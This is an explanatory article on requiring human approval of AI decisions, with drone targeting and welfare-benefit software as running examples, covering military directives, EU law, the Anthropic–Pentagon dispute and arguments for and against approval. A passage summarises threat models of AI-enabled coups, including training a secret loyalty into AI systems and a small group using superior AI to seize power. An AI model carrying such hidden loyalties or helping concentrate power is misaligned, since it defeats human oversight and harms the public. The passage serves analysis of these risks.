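# Requiring human approval of AI decisions: when it protects and when it only delays

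## What a human approval requirement is and where one applies

A human approval requirement is a rule that a person must agree to an action proposed by an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it can go ahead. Armies, welfare offices, hospitals and software companies use such rules, and several legislatures have written something like them into law or are trying to. Supporters expect the person to stop the system's mistakes. Critics reply that the person often stops few of them while delaying useful actions. Either side can be right, depending on the decision and the person reviewing it.

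One example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets by itself. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has identified a potential target, an operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort. If the software classes a truck behind the front as a rocket launcher and proposes to hit it, the operator has to look at the picture and approve or reject the strike.

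Suppose a welfare office uses software to check housing benefit applications. The software compares one application with tax records, finds income that the applicant did not declare, and proposes a refusal. A caseworker has to sign off before the refusal letter goes out.

The operator and the caseworker are both reviewers, people who approve or veto what an AI system proposes. The welfare software is a decision-support system, which recommends or ranks options and leaves the formal decision to a person. If Anduril's customers let the drone attack without the operator's approval, it would be an autonomous weapon, one that can select and engage targets after activation without further human intervention.

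Judging a reviewer takes two numbers, the share of wrong decisions they veto (the catch rate) and the share of right decisions they veto (the wrongful veto rate). Suppose the welfare software proposes 1,000 refusals in a month and 100 of them are wrong. A caseworker who vetoes 60 of the wrong refusals and 45 of the 900 right ones has a catch rate of 60% and a wrongful veto rate of 5%. The total of 105 vetoes is almost useless on its own, because a caseworker who vetoed 10 wrong refusals and 95 right ones would have the same total.

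Requiring approval also loses some of the value of a correct action when that action has to wait for a person. If the truck really is a rocket launcher, it may fire or drive off while the operator studies the picture. Delaying a correct refusal by a week usually does little harm, but delaying a correct grant of benefit by a week may leave a tenant unable to pay the rent.

How well an approval requirement works depends heavily on the reviewer. An engaged reviewer puts real effort into checking the case before deciding. An opinionated reviewer has a view based on their own information or values and is willing to act on it against the AI. A caseworker can have one quality without the other. Some read every page of the file and then defer to the software anyway, while others have firm views about claimants and never open the file. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion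 or the absence of a warning instead of checking for oneself, works against both qualities.

### Forms of human involvement

Approval before each action is the strongest of several arrangements that people loosely call human oversight. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Form | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Agrees to each proposal | The action does not happen |
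| Veto window | Has a limited time to stop each action | The action happens when the time runs out |
| Supervision | Watches the system and can break in | The system carries on |
| Advance authorisation | Sets the type of target, the area and the period beforehand | The system acts within those limits |
| Review afterwards | Examines what the system did | The action stands |

Writers on the subject often group these arrangements under three terms. A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each action. A human is "on the loop" when a person watches and can intervene, which covers both the veto window and supervision. A human is "out of the loop" when no person is involved while the system acts, though someone may have set its limits beforehand or may study the results later.

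The distinction between the first two rows is older than modern AI. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about remote-controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and decides for itself whether to tell anyone. At level five the computer picks an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six it carries the action out unless the human stops it in time. The two levels therefore have opposite results when the human doesn't respond. If the caseworker is off sick for a fortnight, the office builds up a backlog at level five, but at level six it sends out two weeks of refusals that nobody has read. If the enemy jams the drone's radio link, the strike goes ahead only at level six.

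A veto window limits the delay to the length of the window, but every error the reviewer fails to notice in time takes effect. An approval requirement ensures that someone approves each decision before it takes effect, but not that they think about it first.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scale to treat gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out as separate stages, each with its own level of automation. This distinction matters for both examples. The caseworker who signs every letter has full control over the last stage, but that control may protect less than it appears to if the software has also selected which records to pull and which discrepancy to put at the top of the screen.

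Jamming is one reason armies are interested in the lower rows of the table. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as able to operate where radio control is impossible. Just Security reports that it can use AI to find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. The Israeli Harpy has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s. A crew that launches such a weapon has given advance authorisation. Human judgment goes into choosing the target type, place and time, and it ends before the weapon finds a target.

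Such judgment can be out of date by the time the system acts. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, so it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. If the attack then violates the laws of war, it is also unclear whether the commander is responsible.

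The order of strength in the table is therefore only a rough guide to how much control a person has. A commander who authorises attacks on radar emitters in an empty stretch of desert for one hour has arguably judged more carefully than an operator who gets five seconds per target.

One also cannot tell from the hardware what form human involvement takes. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, but its users reportedly run it with an operator in the loop. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone states that a human operator carries out its precision strikes in full, but after a 2021 United Nations report on its use in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked retreating forces with no data link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes this.

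### What the person is there for

A rule that requires a person's approval before an AI system acts can serve four purposes, and a rule that serves one well may do nothing for the others.

Most people think first of catching errors as the purpose of human approval. For example, a reviewer might notice that the software has mistaken a farm truck for a launcher, or a one-off gift for undeclared income. How well approval serves this purpose depends on how often reviewers catch errors, how often they veto correct decisions, and how much harm the delay causes. If the software is accurate enough and the reviewer careless enough, requiring approval makes things worse.

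Human approval can also guard against abuse of power by the people who give an AI its orders, even when the AI works correctly. A minister might, for example, want benefits stopped in districts that voted against the government. Officials and soldiers can refuse such an order, and the need for their cooperation has always restrained the people above them to some degree. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona told the news site NOTUS that killing and going to war both become easier once AI takes people out of the decision to kill. To guard against this kind of abuse, a reviewer must do more than check that the target matches the description. The reviewer must judge the order itself and be able to refuse it without losing their job.

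A third purpose is to assign responsibility. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". A signature assigns responsibility even if the person who signs has read nothing, so the rule can produce someone to blame without preventing the harm. This leaves open whether it is fair to blame a person who had five seconds to decide.

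Lastly, the rule may express respect for the person affected by the decision. An applicant may want a person to read their letter, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than a person would. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York made the military version of this argument: "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Error statistics cannot settle this kind of argument. But the rule shows the applicant little respect if the caseworker signs without reading the letter.

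The purposes also call for different designs. An office that only wants to catch errors would send its reviewers the doubtful cases and let the AI decide the clear ones. If it wants to respect applicants, it has to offer human review to anyone who asks, even if their case is hopeless. To make someone responsible for each decision, it has to put a name on every file, and to protect against abuse, it needs reviewers whom the boss cannot easily replace.

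### What military rules demand

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* recounts that Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. The publicly known version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Its best-known clause requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force.

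The clause does not require a human in the loop or oblige operators to be in constant control of a weapon, and nobody has formally defined "appropriate". American diplomats at the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. They have a point, since a ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile cannot deliberate the way a committee choosing a building to bomb can. But Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had kept the phrase from 2012 and missed the chance to clarify it. That complaint also seems right, because a standard with no minimum is very hard to violate. A commander who sets a target type, an area and a time limit and then leaves the weapon to operate on its own might well comply.

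The Directive requires approval for the weapon, not for the strike. Senior officials must review most kinds of autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the forces field them. The people who use the weapons must also follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) summarised the safeguards, saying the procedures ensure that the weapons work as intended, have geographical limits, allow for termination and resist enemy tampering.

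Officials sometimes overstate what the Directive requires. The official who spoke to NOTUS maintained that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop". The text contradicts this, because it defines a class of weapons that need no operator after activation and sets out how to get one approved. The statement may still be accurate about practice. Just Security reads the policy as authorising no offensive, fully autonomous weapons at present, and knows of no report that the United States has deployed any, though the Pentagon has not said so directly.

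It also barely covers decision-support systems. Its categories apply to weapons, and an ordinary bomb dropped by a human pilot is not an autonomous weapon even if an AI model proposed the target. In the war with Iran that began in 2026, American forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude to help find targets, a practice that came under scrutiny after a mistaken strike on a girls' school in Minab. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software-driven kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to hitting it, should itself count as a weapon system.

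The Directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, some months after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It ordered an update to the Directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, the Directive's first fixed revision schedule. One of its stated aims is to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego objected that the deadline left little time to study what weaker testing might do, and warned that adversaries could deliberately provoke accidents in systems the Pentagon had fielded in haste. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. The deadline passed on 3 September, but as of early December no new version appears to be public,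 so the 2023 text is still the best available guide to American policy.

Congress has meanwhile been working on a statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 in June, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* gives the committee vote as 18 to 9. The draft would turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It is more concrete than the Directive about what this involves. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to:

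- allow human operators to supervise them, and give those operators adequate monitoring data;
- include ways to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes for manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The Pentagon would also have to log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository. Most of these duties describe a human on the loop. The draft would not require anyone to approve each strike, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would go further than an approval requirement in one case, by banning the use of AI or autonomy to decide on the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon. AI could still help choose nuclear targets, though a separate bill from Gillibrand would forbid that. The draft adds little to the Directive's account of what human judgment consists of.

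None of this is law yet. Both chambers released versions of the defence bill on 8 December 2026, but differences remained between them (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). The committee's rules on autonomous weapons will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

No treaty fills the gap. States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the last night. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding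 elements". By about two in the morning, the draft was a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Jurist reports that a group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that the parties will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", another phrase without an agreed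 definition. The pessimists have the stronger case, since any single state can block the final text.

### What European law demands in civil decisions

The welfare applicant is in a somewhat better position than the people near the truck, at least in the European Union. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of housing benefit clearly has such effects.

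The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises the decision. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards are mostly about respecting the person affected, who has to invoke them. They apply after the machine has decided, so they are closer to review than to approval. A welfare office would normally rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, where the article requires only "suitable measures" and leaves the legislature to define them.

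Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if the caseworker really decides, with the software's proposal as one input. An office could therefore try to avoid the article by having someone sign whatever the software produces, and courts have had to rule on such token involvement.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead concerns the design of the system. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. (The Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes, so it does not apply to the drone.) Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, which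 the article mentions by name. Organisations that use the systems have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

For most systems, this requires only that a person be able to step in, not that a person agree first. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

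These duties were to start applying in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. Until December 2027, a refused applicant can rely on Article 22 and any national law that adds to it, but the AI Act does not oblige the maker of the welfare software to build it so that a caseworker can oversee it.

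## The case for requiring a person's approval

The rules in force today mostly require that a person be able to step in. Many think this is too little, including the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, most of the states at the treaty talks in Geneva, and some soldiers who have had to decide whether to fire.

Proposals for human control of weapons are narrower than the slogans suggest. Since 2021 the ICRC has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict the rest by target type, area, duration and setting. Under these rules, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself could stay legal. Stop Killer Robots wants new international law "to ensure human control over force". Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous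 Killing* (2026) backs a draft treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Austria has been one of the most active states. Alexander Schallenberg, then its foreign minister, told a conference in Vienna in 2024 that humans should keep the decision over who lives and who dies.

If the law forbids weapons that select human targets on their own, a person has to choose those targets. This comes close to an approval requirement, though it doesn't mean that a person must approve every shot.

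Supporters give four reasons, often together. Separating them helps because progress in AI weakens the argument about mistakes but strengthens the one about obedience.

### A person may see what the machine misses

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, gives the example of a child crouching beside a road in a ruined city. The child could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A soldier judges which from the child's behaviour and from what else is happening in the street, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. The enemy is also trying hard to look like something else. Ramos limits the argument to close combat on the ground, and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. Human Rights Watch has a similar worry about the use of such weapons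 at protests, where they would have to read subtle signs of what people intend.

Supporters also point to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false.

Machines can also repeat a mistake on a scale that people can't. Suppose 500 drones run the same software, which mistakes a common grain trailer for a rocket launcher. In harvest week, all 500 may make that error within an hour. Five hundred human gunners might make more errors in total, but their errors would vary, and news of the first dead farmer might reach the other gunners in time. A reviewer who knows it is harvest week can stop the strikes, but probably not if the only thing they see is a red box labelled "launcher".

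Ramos's story shows how hard it is to have that kind of independent view. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in the same place. He authorised his men to fire, but the location was wrong and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos was as engaged as a reviewer can be, but all the information he had supported the mistake. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sensors might have helped, though he would still leave the decision to a person. The story is good evidence that AI should advise whoever decides, but weaker evidence that a person should decide, since a person made this mistake.

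The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) thinks this problem runs through the whole debate. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier, who sees the world accurately and thinks about it rationally. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that experienced operators could use such weapons to advance the aims of those who want to ban them. Bo (2025), replying to Heller, rejects framing the issue as a contest between humans and machines, and also rejects the prediction that the machines will aim with unprecedented accuracy.

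Heller's point matters less for an approval requirement than it first appears, because the relevant comparison is between the machine alone and the machine with a reviewer. Even a mediocre reviewer who doesn't veto too many good strikes can improve the result if their mistakes differ from the machine's.

Better AI would still weaken this argument. *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that the pace of change is a major problem for any ban based on the technology of the day. Ramos replies that the obstacle is judgment, which more data and computing power won't supply. He may be right about street fighting for a while, because an enemy who learns what the software looks for will stop showing it. But his claim that "AI computes; it does not judge" doesn't settle much, because the safety of the child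 by the road depends on how often the person or machine deciding gets it wrong.

### People can refuse an order

Even a perfectly accurate weapon does not protect demonstrators if the person giving it orders wants them shot. Rulers have always needed soldiers to carry out such orders, and soldiers sometimes refuse.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He observes that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. An army of drones would remove those limits. His main fear is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run such an army without anyone else's cooperation. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reports that he later said one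 leader might command 10 million drones.

Amodei worries about democracies too. They have safeguards against turning the army on the population, but a government might get round those safeguards because AI tools need so few operators. He thinks autonomous weapons have legitimate uses in defending countries such as Ukraine and Taiwan, so he suggests more direct oversight instead of a ban, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

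*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could make it easier to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone with access to the systems' training could give them a secret loyalty that would remain after the army adopted them. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that is far better at planning and hacking than anyone else's. In each case, the plotters would need fewer people to go along with them.

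The protection that human approval provides can depend as much on who the people are as on how many there are. Suppose a ruler's order to fire on a crowd needs 20 crews, each crew has a 10% chance of refusing, the crews decide independently, and one refusal is enough to stop the attack. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the ruler uses drones that need approval from only two operators, each with the same 10% chance of refusing, the chance that both obey is 81%. If the ruler instead keeps the 20 crews but chooses them for loyalty, so that each has only a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that all obey is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, nearly the same as with two operators.

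In practice, refusals can spread from one unit to the next, which makes them more powerful than adding them up would indicate, but a single refusal rarely stops an order from being carried out. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership replaced and later imprisoned him, and his army went in under other officers.

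An approval requirement therefore preserves this check only if many people have to approve, they have their own views about what is right, and the leadership can't easily replace them. If the law let one hand-picked officer sign for a whole swarm, the check would be nearly gone even though a person had approved the attack. Reviewers' own views matter most here, because even a careful reviewer who shares the ruler's aims will approve the target list.

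Human soldiers are an unreliable check on a government, because they often commit atrocities under orders. Human armies carried out the massacres of the twentieth century, and their soldiers also raped and looted without orders. Machines would not do that on their own initiative, so a government that intends to obey the law might well commit fewer crimes with them. The refusal argument concerns governments that do not intend to obey the law, or that stop intending to after they buy the drones. Even an unreliable check on such governments is worth having, because a successful coup can be very hard to undo.

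This argument gets stronger as AI improves, because a ruler has to persuade fewer people when machines do more of the work. AI that refused to take part would be an exception, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build systems that will not assist a coup. That could help a good deal if several independent bodies had to agree to any change in the training. But a ruler who controls the training can remove the refusal from every drone at once, which is harder to do with soldiers.

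### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The worries about reliability and abuse of power both came up in a contract negotiation in early 2026. The Pentagon had used a government version of Claude since March 2025, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

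Anthropic had a different reason for each refusal. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to help improve the systems' reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He added that the guardrails such weapons need don't exist yet. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection of principle that greater accuracy would not resolve.

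The company's main public reason for its position on autonomous weapons was that AI was not reliable enough. Better AI would remove that objection, so the episode was not a stand on principle against such weapons. Amodei also feared that too few people would control them, which greater reliability would not fix, but the statement hardly mentions this. The dispute was also about future uses, since the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to run Claude, or any other leading model, inside an autonomous weapon.

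The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not decide such things. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a later post by Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, which said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon from outside the department, citing the uncertainty created when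 a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

This argument has some merit. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. The Pentagon also believed that the company wanted to approve particular operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, wrote that it had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. That would have been a terrible approval requirement, because the operation would have had to wait while someone far from the battlefield decided by telephone.

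But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage terms. The company had no technical way to enforce those terms, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and could not stop or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

The courts have so far split because the Pentagon used two different laws. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in the California case, ruled that one designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was never meant to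 cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, but the second designation stands in the meantime. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

Neither ruling settles whether a person must approve what a weapon does. Human Rights Watch took the Pentagon's conduct as a sign that it is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, and added that a January memo had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment over the use of force. The claim about the memo seems mistaken, because the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as part of the Directive in April. A company's refusal, like a general's, achieves little when a replacement is ready, and Human Rights Watch notes that the Pentagon swiftly signed a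 deal with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use".

### Someone has to answer for a death

A reliable autonomous weapon under lawful orders will still sometimes kill the wrong person. The philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in *Killer Robots* (2007) who would then be responsible. The programmers can say they warned the army that the system might act unpredictably, and the commander can say the machine chose the target. The machine can't be punished in any sense that would mean something to the victim's family. Sparrow compared it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for adults to fully control the outcome but isn't fully responsible either. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons is unethical. Writers now call the problem the responsibility gap.

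Requiring approval seems to close the gap in responsibility by having a person decide whether the machine may kill. When Ramos's men fired at the wrong place, he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. A program could be written to output the same statement, but a court-martial could not try it for the decision.

The best reply is that the commander who releases the weapon has also made a decision. If an officer sends a drone with a known error rate into a crowded town, a court can ask whether that was reckless, just as it could if the officer had shelled the town. Human Rights Watch thinks it would be difficult to hold operators or developers to account because the systems are opaque and unpredictable. Bo disputes that gaps in accountability must always exist, whether or not AI caused the mistake. Legislatures can narrow these gaps, for example by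 making the state pay compensation or making manufacturers liable for defects. The problem also isn't unique to machines, since human soldiers who make honest mistakes often go unpunished too.

That reply works fairly well for a missile launched at a radar station an hour earlier. It works less well for a system that chooses its own targets for weeks, because the deaths it causes have less and less to do with anything the commander decided. More capable AI would cause fewer wrongful deaths, but armies would probably give it longer and vaguer missions, and each death would be harder to trace to a person's choice.

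Requiring approval makes a person accountable for an AI's decision only if the reviewer had the time and information to reject it. Otherwise, the blame may fall on the least powerful person involved.

### The objection to being killed or judged by a machine

Even if a court could always find someone responsible, some people would still object to a machine deciding who dies. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide to kill people. He called on states to pause the development of weapons that could do so. The philosopher Peter Asaro had argued the year before that a lawful killing requires a human being to consider whether it is justified, much as a trial requires a judge to consider the case. In his view, an automated process can't meet that requirement,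 even if it always reaches the decision a good judge would have reached.

*Crimes of Dispassion* warns against letting violence become too systematic, and notes that systematic killing marked colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. Stop Killer Robots uses the phrase "digital dehumanisation" for the way technology can reduce people's value. A benefit applicant who wants a person to read their letter is raising a milder form of the same objection.

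Asaro's argument requires the reviewer to consider carefully the person on the screen. An operator who just taps "approve" on the fortieth target of the shift has not met that standard.

The dignity argument also applies to more weapons than most of its supporters want. Heller rejects one version of it, which holds that a decision to kill requires a combatant who can suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates 30 kilometres away risks fairly little and never sees the people it hits. If dying without anyone having considered you as an individual is an indignity, artillery crews have been inflicting it for over a century. Heyns's supporters can answer that this was always bad and that autonomous weapons would make it worse. That answer is consistent, but it means autonomous weapons would worsen an existing wrong and are no longer a special case.

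The dignity argument doesn't depend on accuracy, so no improvement in accuracy refutes it. But if autonomous weapons become accurate enough, requiring human approval will lead to more deaths than going without it. Suppose strikes that a person approves kill ten civilians by mistake in a month, and an autonomous weapon doing the same job would kill six. Requiring approval for the sake of dignity would then mean four more deaths, and it isn't obvious that the people living near the targets would accept that. If the two methods killed equal numbers, the preference for a human decision would be easy to defend.

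## The case for letting AI act without waiting, and what delay costs

Frank Kendall, who ran the US Air Force from 2021 to 2025, would accept machines that decide whom to kill if they make fewer mistakes than people. Once AI does the job better, he told a roundtable in July 2026, "let the AI do it". According to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), he added that you first have to be confident that it is better, and that it should outperform people even at their best. His examples favored the machine, and included a rifle range with pop-up targets and a traffic stop by a police robot programmed not to shoot.

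Most arguments for skipping approval are about time. Missiles can arrive within seconds, jammers cut the link to the operator, one person can't approve the actions of hundreds of machines, and the enemy may act without waiting for approval. Makers of driverless cars make a similar argument about crashes, and makers of medical AI make one about queues. The harm from waiting ranges from a sunk ship to almost nothing.

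### Machines that are never afraid

The roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech developed the argument about better decisions in the late 2000s, starting from how people behave in war. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or their property.

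Arkin thought fear and anger explained much of this. A soldier who waits to be sure that a figure in a doorway is armed may be killed, so soldiers shoot early. A robot doesn't have to protect itself and can hold its fire until the figure shoots. It also won't get angry and shoot to avenge a dead friend.

Arkin proposed software called an "ethical governor" that would check each attack before the robot made it. It would allow the attack only if the robot's orders required it and no rule drawn from the laws of war forbade it. But a rule against shooting children won't prevent the attack if the robot has labelled the child a fighter. Arkin knew that recognition was the hard part. He did not claim that the machines of the time were good enough, and he supported a moratorium until they could at least match soldiers.

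Arkin's argument fits awkwardly with the one about speed, because his robot is safer when it can wait. The advantage also comes largely from distance. An operator watching through a drone's camera from a bunker 20 kilometres away has much less to fear than a soldier in the street, so an army can get much of the benefit while still requiring a person's approval, though the operator can still be tired or vengeful. No comparison of soldiers and autonomous weapons on a real battlefield appears to be public, so Arkin's claim remains a plausible prediction.

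### An enemy who does not wait

In 2016, Kendall warned that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control while its adversaries let robots pull the trigger (Breaking Defense, 2016). Army leaders replied that robots with no human in the loop would shoot civilians. By December 2023 he was blunter: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." He said people could supervise the AI, but thought a side that tried to intervene would lose too (U.S. Air Force, *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*).

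The argument for letting AI act without waiting for human approval fits air combat well. A dogfight can be decided in seconds, and there are usually no civilians between the two aircraft. Kendall has flown in an F-16 under AI control and judged the AI as good as the experienced pilot in the opposing aircraft.

In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, Kendall (2026) also doubts that a treaty could restrain the enemy. He explains that human control of a modern weapon comes down to a switch, usually digital, that a person must close. An army can automate everything else openly and hide a few lines of code that close the switch. Only very intrusive inspections would find them. Instead of relying on a treaty, he would punish the people responsible for unlawful killings, including designers and testers, and have a named official certify each system, much as regulators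 certify aircraft.

He is probably right about inspections. But if an enemy cheats, a country has reason to drop its own approval requirement only where the seconds saved would decide the fight. Elsewhere, an enemy that skips approval mostly wastes its drones if they fire a little sooner but at the wrong trucks.

Officials who demand speed often want the military to adopt AI faster, rather than to let it act without human approval. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". The memo (Department of War, 2026) orders the newest AI models into use within 30 days of their public release and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It covers testing, contracts, data and hiring, but does not mention human approval of strikes. The Autonomous Warfare Command that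 Hegseth announced in September is also aimed at slow purchasing, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach initial capability by October 2027. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists eight bottlenecks that slow the adoption of military AI.

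An operator's approval takes seconds or minutes. Removing it would not get drones to the front any sooner, because it would not speed up weapons purchases, which can take years.

### Seconds to impact

The best and oldest case for acting without approval comes from automated weapons. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile battery can pick and engage targets by themselves under set conditions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls such autonomy "a half-century-old reality". Breaking Defense (2024) explains that the automatic modes are for threats too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

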